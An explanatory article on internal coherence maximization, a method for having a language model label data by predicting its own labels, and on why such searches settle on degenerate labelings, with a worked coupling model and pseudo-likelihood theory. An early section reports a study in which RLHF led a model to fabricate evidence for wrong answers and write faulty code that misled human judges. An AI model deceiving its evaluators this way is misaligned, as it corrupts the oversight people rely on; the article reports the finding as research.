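# Degenerate fixed points when language models label data by predicting their own labels

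## How a model labels data by predicting its own labels

Unsupervised elicitation means getting a language model to use its existing knowledge on a task without any outside labels. Given a set of unlabeled examples, such as a few thousand correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems, a search procedure looks for a labeling, which assigns one label (usually "True" or "False") to every example. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), an algorithm that researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions introduced in 2025, looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. It hides each label in turn and measures the probability the model assigns to it given the other labeled examples.

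Labels that fit together in this way are often correct, but some labelings fit together very well and are useless. If every label is "True", for instance, each one is easy to guess from the others, but the labels carry no information about which solutions are right.

### Why leave human labels out

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of it, which produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a base model. The model gains knowledge of the world by learning to predict text, an insight that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) treats as the basis of the field. In post-training, developers make the base model usable by training it further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or rewarding it for outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback,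 RLHF). Both techniques assume that people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

That assumption can fail even when people are only short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer. They also hired 10 engineering and computer science students to judge its programs, with ten minutes each. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent in one question-answering setup, and on programs it rose by 18 percentage points. The model had learned to fabricate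 evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty code that passed the simple tests people tend to try. This is the mild form of the problem, since careful people without a time limit could still establish which answers were right.

The problem is harder when nobody can label the data reliably. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) warns that it may get worse as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable. One response is easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a model on easy examples with known labels in the hope that the skill extends to hard ones. Jiaxin Wen, who led the study of misled judges, later led the work on ICM, which needs no known labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the announcement of ICM by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, justifies this approach on the grounds that ordinary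 post-training might teach a superhuman model to tell people what they want to hear.

ICM assumes that the base model already has the concept its developers want and only needs help applying it. That concept can be hard to see. When asked to judge math solutions without examples, base models from Meta's Llama 3 family are right about 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They do much better once something shows them what the task is. The usual terms for ways of doing this come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, and the model picks up the task from them without any change to its weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what it learned in training). Fine-tuning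 changes the weights through further training on a dataset for the task. Solved examples and training data both require labels, which ICM aims to get from the model itself.

### The score

ICM gives every candidate labeling a score. Most of the score is mutual predictability, the sum over all examples of the log probability that the model gives each label when shown all the other labels:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without (xᵢ, yᵢ))

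Here D is the labeled dataset, xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and p is the base model's probability. To compute one term, ICM puts the other labeled examples into a few-shot prompt, adds xᵢ at the end, and reads off the probability the model gives yᵢ as the next word. The highest possible total is zero. A label with probability 0.9 adds −0.11 to the sum and one with probability 0.01 adds −4.6, so one label at 0.01 lowers the total as much as about forty labels at 0.9.

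According to Wen and colleagues, the aim is to push all the labels toward a single concept that is coherent to the model. Correctness is one such concept, but the formula includes neither correctness nor the question the developers wanted answered.

The rest of the score is a penalty, I(D), which counts the contradictions among the labels. Each task comes with a logical consistency constraint, a rule forbidding certain combinations. Two solutions that give different answers to the same math problem cannot both be True, and neither can "A beats B" and "B beats A". The full score is

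U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability against the penalty. ICM's designers start with α at 50. A high value tends to give better labels but can also make the search reject nearly everything it tries, in which case they lower it to 20 or 30. They decide this by watching how fast the search moves. Checking against correct labels would defeat the purpose.

The paper also gives a toy example with four statements about what is harmless. Statement 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and statement 2 is the reverse. Statement 3 is that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and statement 4 is the reverse. Each statement can be labeled "True" or "False", which gives 16 possible labelings. The two statements in each pair must have opposite labels, which leaves four. Two of these mix their standards, for example by favoring honesty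 over lying but hacking over correct code, so a model that has the concept of harmlessness can't predict one half of the labeling well from the other. The other two labelings follow harmlessness and its exact opposite. Both are consistent, but the model assigns a higher probability to "True" for statements 2 and 4 than to "False" for both, so the labeling False, True, False, True gets the top score.

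### The search

Four statements allow a complete check. A dataset of 256 examples has 2²⁵⁶ possible labelings, so ICM has to search, and it borrows from simulated annealing, a standard technique that tolerates some bad moves early on in order to avoid getting stuck. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick about eight examples at random, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. It may be one that already has a label.
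3. Show the model the examples labeled so far, and give the new one whichever label the model finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the combinations that the constraint allows and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the score U before and after. If it went up, keep the change. If it went down by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise discard it.
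6. Lower T a little and return to step 2.

The temperature, T, starts at 10 and falls toward 0.01. The search accepts many changes that lower the score while T is high, but almost nothing except improvements once T is low. In a trial with 128 examples, the search took 2.0 to 3.9 rounds per example, depending on the dataset.

Step 5 is stricter than it looks. A newly labeled example brings its own term into the sum, and that term is never positive. Taken literally, then, mutual predictability rises only if the newcomer makes the existing labels easier to predict, and by enough to cover its own cost. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, guessed that rejections of this kind lead the search to label easy examples first and to approach the hard ones with better examples in view. (When they built a similar preference for confident labels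 into a simpler method and ran it for several rounds, it helped little.)

When the search ends, the labels go back to the base model that produced them, either as solved examples in a few-shot prompt or as fine-tuning data.

This method takes a lot of computation. To test one label, the model has to predict every label already in the set again, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end Nvidia chips to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The examples must also be short enough to all fit into one prompt, but a single item of training data for a commercial assistant can run to thousands of words.

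For such data, a variant of ICM uses fine-tuning in place of the prompt. The base model first labels every example zero-shot. Within each group of examples that constrain one another, the program keeps the label the model is most confident in and changes the others to agree with it. It then splits the dataset at random into several parts, or folds, keeping each group within a single fold. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the remaining fold. Then it repairs contradictions, merges the folds, trains the model on the merged labels, and begins another round.

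The variant mostly keeps the central idea of predicting each label from the others, but it uses only the labels outside the same fold. Strictly, this is true only in the first round, because the published procedure trains the model on all the merged labels before the next round starts. Later copies have therefore already been trained on the labels they are about to replace. The variant also drops the accept-or-reject step, so it never computes U, and new labels replace old ones even if the score gets worse. This makes it similar to self-training, an older technique that Xiao and Zhu describe as training a classifier on a small seed of labeled data, using it to label the rest, and then training it on its own output. ICM differs in that it starts without a labeled seed.

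### What the method achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether solutions to school math problems are correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless. In a fourth task, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote. The team chose this task because base models are much better at it than people. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on new examples after fine-tuning on different sets of labels. Golden labels are the benchmark's own correct labels. The last column is for labels from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model that had been through extensive post-training. Each of these labels is the majority of ten GPT-4o answers.

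| Task | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) | 77.0% |

ICM scores within about a point of golden labels on every task that has them, and it beats human labels on Alpaca. The author-gender row is the most relevant to the original problem. Five human annotators, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, scored only about 60 percent on that task. Labels from such annotators would have been a poor guide to what the model could do, and ICM elicited nearly all of that ability without them.

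Some of these results need qualification. The TruthfulQA constraint uses the correct labels to decide which answers must agree with each other, so, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out, the search gets a little information about the correct answers. They also found that much simpler methods close most of the same gap on these benchmarks, and they had trouble reproducing ICM's runs. The near-tie with golden labels was found with training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, golden labels gained roughly another ten points and the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, although nobody in that comparison ran ICM at the larger size. Canavan and colleagues argue more broadly that benchmarks like these are unusually favorable to unsupervised methods.

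Still, accuracy alone does not explain how well ICM's labels work as examples. When the team randomly flipped labels to produce a second set that was equally accurate but less coherent, models given that set as examples did clearly worse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) reports the same effect in a task where a model predicts how people in a given country answer survey questions. The model was right 71.7 percent of the time with ICM labels as examples and 71.2 percent with the real survey answers, while labels as accurate as ICM's but less coherent were no better than no examples at all. This effect helps ICM when its labels are right, but if coherence is what makes a set of labels influence the model, a coherent set of wrong labels should influence it too.

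By January 2026 the team had also trained a full assistant this way. They used ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of human judges during reinforcement learning, and then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet over 250,000 episodes. For comparison, they trained a matching assistant with a reward model that had learned from the human labels Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants tied on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on math and code. A third reward model scored them, rather than people, so the tie is limited evidence that they are equally good. When the ICM and human-label reward models were each trained on about 5,000 comparisons, the one with human labels was more accurate on average, and on two difficult test sets it reached 66 percent while most others stayed close to chance.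 ICM can bring out only what is already prominent in the model. Its designers confirmed this by testing it on an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, which it could not discover.

### An earlier method, and the weakness both share

ICM's best-known forerunner, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, instead of its predictions. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. CCS writes out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations for each version. It subtracts the average of each group so that the words "Yes" and "No" stop being the main difference. Then it looks for a direction, a weighted sum of the activations, that converts the two versions into probabilities of being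 true, p⁺ and p⁻. The search tries to minimize two terms. The consistency term, (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Assigning 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so CCS adds a confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which pushes the smaller probability toward zero. The confidence term alone would allow a different degenerate solution, calling everything false, so CCS needs both. Neither term determines which end of the direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading scored higher. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2 percent, against 67.2 percent for zero-shot prompts with their answers balanced half and half, and 83.7 percent for a similar probe trained on correct labels.

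CCS scored well below ICM on ICM's benchmarks, with 67.0 percent on GSM8K, 63.0 on TruthfulQA and 53.0 on Alpaca. The comparison is slightly unfair to CCS, which trains only a small probe, while ICM fine-tunes the model. The ICM paper also attributes the gap to CCS's reliance on simple logic, which many prominent features besides truth satisfy. Mutual predictability is more demanding because it also includes the many loose, probabilistic ways in which one answer bears on another, which no short list of rules could capture.

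Mutual predictability is not enough on its own. In the harmlessness example, suppose all four statements are labeled "True". This labeling is absurd because it implies that lying is both more and less harmless than honesty. Yet a model that sees three statements labeled "True" may well expect the fourth to be "True" as well, and if it expects this strongly enough, mutual predictability is high. Only the penalty for contradictions lowers the labeling's score. "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models", which introduced ICM, acknowledges that maximizing mutual predictability alone has a degenerate solution, which is to give every example the same label.

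## Fixed points and what makes one degenerate

A search that reaches the labeling "True" for everything may never move away from it. That alone doesn't show how serious a problem the labeling is, because a stable labeling may not have the best score, and a search may never find the labeling that does. Whether a labeling is stable also depends on how the procedure updates its labels.

### What it means for labels to settle

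The simplest procedure takes a fully labeled dataset, hides one label at a time, and replaces it with whichever label the language model finds most probable given the rest. (Statisticians have cleaned up noisy images with this rule since the 1980s, under the name iterated conditional modes.) A labeling is a fixed point of this procedure if no replacement changes anything. In symbols, for every example i,

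yᵢ = argmax over y of p(y | xᵢ, D without (xᵢ, yᵢ))

ICM proposes new labels this way, then applies its acceptance test. The condition only covers changing one label at a time, so changing fifty together might still make the labels fit together better.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure that draws each new label at random, in proportion to the language model's probabilities. A label with probability 0.9 still changes one time in ten, so in general no single labeling stays fixed. However, the share of time the procedure spends on each labeling does settle, and these shares are called its stationary distribution. If a labeling is drawn from that distribution, the labeling one update later follows the same distribution.

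The proof compares two labelings that differ in one label. The joint probability of each labeling can be calculated one label at a time, with the differing label last. Everything before that label is the same, so the ratio of the two joint probabilities equals the ratio of the probabilities for the last label. The procedure uses those same probabilities to move between the two labelings, so if it visits labelings in proportion to their joint probability, it moves equally often in each direction. In the long run, it therefore spends time on each labeling in proportion to its joint probability (or to a power β of it, if the procedure sharpens the label probabilities by raising them to that power). The proof assumes that every labeling can be reached from every other and that the order of the examples doesn't matter. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is only roughly true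 of a few-shot prompt.

Repeated fine-tuning changes both the weights and the labels. If T(D) is the model that results from training on the labeled dataset D, and L(M) is the set of labels that a model M predicts, then a fixed point is a pair of D and T(D) for which L(T(D)) = D. Almost any labels can meet this condition, because a large model can memorize them and repeat them. Splitting the data into folds, as the fine-tuning variant of ICM does, makes the condition meaningful, because each label must then come from a copy of the model that did not train on it in that round. If each round also continues from the previous round's weights, the labels can stop changing while the weights are still changing.

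### Stable, top-scoring and reachable

Qiu and colleagues give an example about sauces that separates these properties. Someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.3. The only other possible combinations are the four with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries, each with probability 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination. It is also stable, because mayonnaise on one makes mayonnaise on the other certain. But a sampler that starts from mustard and ketchup will never reach it, since mayonnaise on the burger has probability zero when there is ketchup on the fries. If the excluded combinations had some tiny probability instead, the sampler would eventually reach it, perhaps after a very long time.

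In theory, simulated annealing is guaranteed to find the top-scoring labeling if it cools slowly enough. Purdue University's lecture notes *EE641 Digital Image Processing II* (2012) give the schedule as T = NΔ/log(k + 1) at step k, where N is the number of pixels (here, examples) and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. With 256 examples and a gap of only 1, the temperature would take e²⁵⁶ (about 10¹¹¹) steps to fall to 1. ICM's temperature also falls with the logarithm of the step number, but it starts at 10 whatever the size of the dataset, and the search takes only a few steps per example. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to ICM, and where its search ends depends partly on where it starts.

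In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) usually start their search with eight random labels. They report that starting with a label on every example, either random or the model's zero-shot prediction, often traps the search in a poor labeling. Starting with a few wrong labels does less harm. When they made all the initial labels wrong on TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately. They attribute this to the search correcting early mistakes.

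A search can also reach good labels and then lose them. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM on Alpaca, label accuracy climbed to about 75 percent, then collapsed to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Random resampling led to a milder drop in an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, where a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly answered 100 school math problems for 40 rounds. Its accuracy began at 24.9 percent and ended at 35.6 percent, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent. Picking the best round of a noisy run somewhat overstates the peak. Stopping at the peak would require golden labels or another signal that tracks accuracy.

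### A model small enough to solve

It helps to have a case where all of this can be worked out by hand. Let each label yᵢ be +1 for "True" or −1 for "False", and suppose that

P(yᵢ = +1 | the other labels) = σ(2(J·m + hᵢ))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Here m is the mean of the other labels, so it is +1 if they are all "True" and 0 if they are evenly split. The number hᵢ is the language model's own evidence about example i. The coupling, J, sets how strongly the other labels pull on this one. Let half the examples have h = +1 and really be true, and let the other half have h = −1 and really be false. The language model's evidence is therefore right about every single example.

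This is an illustration. J is not a measured property of Llama, Claude or any other language model, and real models respond to much more than the average of the labels in view.

The correct labeling is evenly split between "True" and "False", so in a large dataset m is almost exactly 0 and the coupling has almost no effect. Each label has probability σ(2) = 0.881, which is above one half, so the correct labeling is a fixed point of relabeling. (m is not exactly 0 because hiding a "True" leaves one more "False" than "True" among the rest, which makes m equal to −1/(N − 1). The labeling stays fixed as long as J is below N − 1.) Each label adds log 0.881 = −0.127 to mutual predictability.

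If every example is labeled "True", then m = 1. The examples that are actually true get probability σ(2(J + 1)), which is always high. The false ones get σ(2(J − 1)), which is above one half exactly when J > 1. The other labels then outweigh the evidence, so "All True" is a fixed point even though half its labels are wrong. By symmetry, so is "All False". In a large dataset, the only other fixed point is the correct labeling, because every label follows its evidence when J·m is between −1 and 1 and matches the majority otherwise.

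| J | P("True") for a true example | P("True") for a false example | Score per example, "All True" | Score per example, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.269 | −0.681 | −0.127 |
| 1.0 | 0.982 | 0.500 | −0.356 | −0.127 |
| 1.3 | 0.990 | 0.646 | −0.224 | −0.127 |
| 1.63 | 0.995 | 0.779 | −0.127 | −0.127 |
| 2.0 | 0.998 | 0.881 | −0.065 | −0.127 |

The two scores cross at J ≈ 1.63. To find the crossing exactly, write a for e^(−2J) and set the scores equal, which gives

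(1 + a·e^(−2))(1 + a·e²) = (1 + e^(−2))²

This is the quadratic a² + 7.524a − 0.289 = 0. Its positive solution is a = 0.0382, so J = −½ log 0.0382 = 1.63. In the row for J = 2, the wrong labeling scores better because the false examples are as easy to predict as they were under the right labeling, and the true examples are easier.

When J is between 1 and 1.63, "All True" is stable but doesn't have the top score. Above 1.63 it has the top score (tied with "All False"), but a search may still not find it. For example, if J = 1.8 and plain relabeling starts from eight random labels, there is an 18 in 256 chance (about 7 percent) that seven or eight of them match. In that case the next label follows the majority whatever its evidence, and so does every label after it. A few of the less lopsided starts also end in "All True" or "All False", but most lead to the correct labeling.

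As a common precaution, Mahbub and colleagues repeat the ICM search from several random starting points and keep the labeling with the highest score. This helps when J is between 1 and 1.63, because one successful run outscores all the failed ones. When J = 1.8, repeating the search makes the result worse, because a constant labeling is kept if any run produces one. If each run has at least a 7 percent chance of ending in a constant labeling, ten runs have a better than even chance of producing at least one.

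ICM's acceptance test can also trap the search at a labeling that relabeling would change. At J = 0.9, "All True" is not a fixed point of relabeling, because the model has only a 45 percent chance of calling a false example "True". Suppose ICM proposes to switch that one label to "False". The switched label is now easier to predict, which adds 0.2 to mutual predictability, but every remaining "True" becomes slightly harder to predict, and those losses add up to about 1.03. With α at 50, the search will almost certainly reject the switch once it has cooled a little. By this arithmetic, "All True" is a local peak of mutual predictability for any J above about 0.57, a lower threshold than the one at which plain relabeling would get stuck there. Only the penalty for contradictions could then move the search away from "All True".

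Random resampling behaves differently again. In a large dataset with β = 1, it spends nearly all its time on labelings that are about 88 percent correct until J reaches about 2.1, and on labelings dominated by a single label after that. (Its stationary distribution follows the joint probability of the labels, which is a different score from mutual predictability.)

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a procedure like theirs might find coherent but false answers. They reply that a pretrained model has absorbed so many facts that most false systems of answers start with a low score, though they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. It isn't enough in the coupling model, where the evidence favors the correct label for every example but a constant labeling still wins when the coupling between labels is strong enough relative to that evidence.

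Wen and colleagues found that starting with entirely random labels often traps the real search, which the coupling model does not predict. In the coupling model, such labels are harmless because m is near 0 and one pass of relabeling corrects them all. The discrepancy probably arises because the coupling model leaves out how a base model learns the task from the labeled examples in its prompt. When those labels are noise, the base model also has weaker evidence about the next example.

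### Four kinds of degenerate labeling

The correct labeling is usually a fixed point too, so being one is not a defect. A labeling is degenerate when it scores well for reasons unrelated to the question asked. There are four main kinds of degenerate labeling.

| Kind | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same label everywhere, because each label makes the next one easy to guess | 50% if the classes are balanced |
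| Inverted | The opposite of the correct label everywhere | 0% |
| Majority-class | The more common label everywhere, because most examples really do have it | The share of the more common class |
| Salient but wrong | Whatever some other prominent feature predicts | 50% if that feature is unrelated to the truth |

Constant and majority-class labelings can look identical, but they arise differently. With balanced classes, "All True" and "All False" are equally good, and chance differences at the start determine which one results. With unequal classes, the imbalance pushes the labels toward the majority class, and in the coupling model it can stop the correct labeling from being a fixed point. The accuracy figures are also misleading in opposite ways. One dataset that Canavan and colleagues built consists of sequences of computer commands, 99 percent of them safe in one version of the training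 set. Labeling every sequence safe would be 99 percent accurate there but would miss every attack.

The coupling model as it stands can't produce inverted or salient-but-wrong labels, because its labels can only copy one another directly. It can produce them if we replace J·m with J·sᵢ·c. Here sᵢ is some feature of example i, again +1 or −1, such as whether the statement leans left or right, and c is the mean of sⱼyⱼ over the other examples, which measures how closely their labels track the feature. If the feature is unrelated to the truth, the arithmetic is the same as before, so labels that follow the feature become a fixed point at J = 1 and outscore the correct ones at J = 1.63. A constant labeling is the special case where every example has the same feature value.

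If the feature is the truth itself, the labeling that runs against it is the inverted one. It also becomes a fixed point once J exceeds 1, but its probability for each label, σ(2(J − 1)), is always lower than the correct labeling's, σ(2(J + 1)). The difference comes entirely from the language model's own evidence about which end of the feature is "True".

The feature can be unrelated to facts. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of random resampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones. The science answers drifted into the style of the emotional ones, until one described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked, and they measured style rather than correctness. Still, a shared tone makes answers easier to predict from one another, just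 as a shared label does.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which kind of failure has occurred. In some repeated fine-tuning runs by Shrivastava and colleagues, accuracy fell to between 50 and 55 percent. On balanced data, a constant labeling, labels based on an irrelevant feature, or random labels could each produce that result. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) also finds that, for models that write by gradually filling in masked or noisy text, accuracy on a balanced test set can't distinguish collapse onto one label from balanced performance. Counting how often each label occurs would at least reveal a constant labeling.

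### Hard cases for the definition

If every claim in a dataset is true, "All True" is the correct labeling, but the labels don't show whether the procedure depended on the claims' truth. Replacing a true claim with a false one tests this. In the coupling model, with h = +1 for every example, "All True" is a fixed point at any coupling J. If one example has h = −1 instead, its label switches to "False" when J is below 1 and stays "True" when J is above 1. The "All True" labeling of the original dataset is therefore sound when J is below 1 and degenerate when J is above 1. Degeneracy depends on how the labels would change if the claims were different, so inspecting the finished labels cannot establish it.

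Canavan and colleagues trained each method on sets of math solutions, varying the proportion of correct ones from none to all, and then tested whether it could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions it hadn't seen. CCS did much worse after training on only correct solutions than after training on a balanced set. To the team's surprise, training on only incorrect solutions did not hurt its performance.

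One obvious remedy is to balance the labels in the prompt. The bootstrapping method of Shrivastava and colleagues does this by using equal numbers of examples that the model has labeled "True" and "False". This keeps a constant labeling out of the prompt, but if every claim in the dataset is true, half the examples in the prompt are mislabeled.

Questions the model cannot answer are harder to classify. In the coupling model these have h = 0, so any positive coupling makes a constant labeling both stable and top-scoring, because there is no evidence to overcome. If another feature is available, the labels can follow it instead. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer, and looked for methods that would give confident labels on the math and uncertain ones on the politics. None did. For every unsupervised method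 they tried, the math accounted for less than 60 percent of the variation in truth scores. At 50 percent, the scores would vary as much on the political claims as on the math. Confident labels on such political claims are degenerate by definition, whatever pattern they follow, because there is no answer for them to depend on.

ICM failed to discover the preference for poems about the sun for a different reason. Wen and colleagues asked only which of two poems was better and secretly counted the one that mentioned the sun as correct. If ICM's labels followed the model's own taste in poetry, they were a reasonable answer to the question as worded, and it seems wrong to call them degenerate. The researchers deliberately left their criterion out of the question, and a search over labels cannot make up for that omission.

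In the last case, the labels are correct but for the wrong reason. In another of their datasets, Canavan and colleagues added to each math problem a character who agrees with one of two solutions, chosen at random. If the character instead always agreed with the correct solution, a procedure that copied the character would score 100 percent against golden labels. Its labeling would still be degenerate by the definition, and rightly so, because the labels would be wrong whenever the character was. Golden labels on the same data can't reveal this problem. Revealing it requires examples where the character agrees with the wrong solution, and someone has to know the correct solution to build them.

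## What pseudo-likelihood theory guarantees and what it does not

Mutual predictability is the logarithm of a pseudo-likelihood, the product of each variable's probability given all the others. The statistician Julian Besag introduced pseudo-likelihood in papers of 1974 and 1975. Statisticians have since proved that, under broad conditions, maximizing a pseudo-likelihood recovers the model that produced the observed data. ICM instead starts with a model and searches for labels, so those proofs do not cover it.

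### Fitting a model to known data

Besag's papers dealt with values on a grid, each of which depends on its neighbors. A typical model gives every possible grid a weight, and a grid's probability is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. For 100 yes-or-no values, that total has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) terms. The probability of a single value given all the others is much easier to compute, because only two grids agree with the other 99 values, and comparing their weights is enough. Besag multiplied these easy probabilities together:

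PL(θ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | all the other x; θ)

Here x is the data and θ is the model's adjustable parameters, such as how strongly neighboring variables influence one another. The maximum pseudo-likelihood estimate is the θ that maximizes the product. Kong and Azencott (2014), in *Markov Random Fields and Mass Spectra Discrimination*, used this estimate to model which protein markers occur together in samples from cancer patients. They had to fit roughly 2,000 to 5,000 models for each comparison between groups of patients, and each model took 1 to 15 seconds to fit on an ordinary computer.

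To see why the method works, suppose a value is 1 with probability 0.7, given its neighbors, and 0 otherwise. A model that assigns 1 a probability of 0.7 has an average log probability of 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61. A model that assigns it 0.9 averages only −0.76, because it assigns 0 such a low probability. The average is highest at 0.7. The same is true of every value on the grid, so the expected total is highest when the model gets all the conditional probabilities right. With enough data, the observed total comes close to the expected one, and the best-scoring parameters come close to the true ones, a property called consistency. Kong and Azencott prove consistency for yes-or-no variables that interact in pairs. In their setting the expected score has a single peak, at the true parameters, and the typical error shrinks like 1/√n as the number of observations, n, grows.

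*Near Universal Consistency of the Maximum Pseudolikelihood Estimator for Discrete Models* (Nguyen, 2017) proves a much more general theorem, which covers any discrete variables with a limited range of values. It requires repeated independent observations, a set of candidate models that includes the true one, and conditional probabilities that all come from one joint distribution. Even then, only the conditional probabilities are sure to converge, because several joint distributions can share them. This happens in the sauce example of Qiu and colleagues. Suppose mayonnaise on both burger and fries had probability 0.9 instead of 0.3, and each of the other four combinations had 0.025 instead of 0.175. Mayonnaise on one would still make mayonnaise on the other certain, and the remaining choices would still be evenly split. The two distributions therefore have the same conditional probabilities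 and the same pseudo-likelihood.

Besag's 1974 paper rules out such cases with a condition called positivity, which Green (2011), in *Julian Besag FRS, 1945–2010*, describes as essentially the requirement that any combination of values that can occur locally can also occur globally. If every complete labeling has nonzero probability, you can get from any labeling to any other by changing one label at a time, and the conditional probabilities at each step determine how much more likely one labeling is than the other. On an infinite grid, even positivity isn't enough. Csiszár and Talata (2006), in *Consistent Estimation of the Basic Neighborhood of Markov Random Fields*, point out that the same conditional probabilities can then belong to several joint distributions, but they prove that a criterion based on pseudo-likelihood still identifies which neighbors matter.

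A labeling task also supplies only one set of labels. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Karmakar (2026) show in *Joint Estimation in Potts Model* that one set can be enough to estimate both how strongly the variables influence one another and how strongly each favors particular values on its own. It is enough if each variable interacts with a limited number of others, or if some variables interact much more than others. If every variable interacts equally with every other, as in the Curie–Weiss Potts model, no method can reliably recover both. Every variable then responds to the same average, so the data reveal only the total pull toward each value, not how much of it comes from the other variables.

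One condition for the pseudo-likelihood estimate to exist is that every possible value appears somewhere in the data. If every observed label is "True", the score keeps rising as the model's preference for "True" grows, so no finite parameter value maximizes it. Constant labels therefore cause problems for pseudo-likelihood even when they are observed rather than chosen.

### Choosing the labels instead

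The consistency proof assumes that the person fitting the model can't choose the data. In the example above, the model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a 1 scores lower than the one that assigns 0.7, because three values in ten are 0. A search that could choose the values would make them all 1. The 0.9 model would then average −0.11 and the 0.7 model −0.36, so the wrong model would score higher. If the search could also adjust the model, it would make a 1 certain and score zero, the highest possible score.

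| Problem | Labels | Model | What a maximum means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besag's estimation problem | Observed | Adjustable | The model's conditional probabilities approach the true ones |
| ICM | Chosen | Fixed | The labels are the ones this model can best predict from one another |
| Repeated fine-tuning | Chosen | Adjustable | The model has learned to predict some labeling, whatever it is |

ICM looks for a mode, the labeling with the highest score. Even if the fixed model is perfectly accurate, that labeling may not have the most correct labels. With the original sauce probabilities, mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, and guessing it gets an average of 0.6 of a sauce right out of two. Guessing mustard and ketchup gets 0.7 right, because each is correct 35 percent of the time, even though that pair is less probable. *Optimal Bayesian Estimators for Image Segmentation and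 Surface Reconstruction* (Marroquin, 1985) makes the same point about dividing pictures into regions, where choosing the most probable value for each point separately gives a better estimate than choosing the most probable complete picture. For a language model, the equivalent would be to resample the labels at random for a long time and give each example the label it had most often.

### The precedent in image restoration

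Statisticians first faced the problem of choosing labels under a fixed model when they restored noisy images. In *On the Statistical Analysis of Dirty Pictures*, Besag (1986) considered a picture in which each pixel has an unknown true color and a noisy record of that color. A fixed model describes the noise and the tendency of nearby pixels to match. His method, iterated conditional modes, starts by giving each pixel the color that its own record makes most likely. It then visits the pixels one at a time and sets each to the most probable color given the data and its neighbors' current colors. Geman and McClure observed in their published comments on the paper that this improves the probability of the whole picture step by step and often reaches a satisfying local maximum.

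ICM proposes labels by the same rule as Besag's method but then applies its acceptance test. A change can make the whole labeling more probable but lower mutual predictability by making the other labels harder to predict. ICM usually rejects such a change, whereas Besag's method keeps it.

Besag thought a local peak could be preferable to the most probable picture, which may reflect undesirable large-scale properties of the assumed model. For example, a rule that neighboring pixels tend to match is sensible for small patches, but if the rule is strong enough, the most probable picture can be a single color throughout. A search that starts from each pixel's own record and stops at a nearby peak is less likely to produce a single-color picture.

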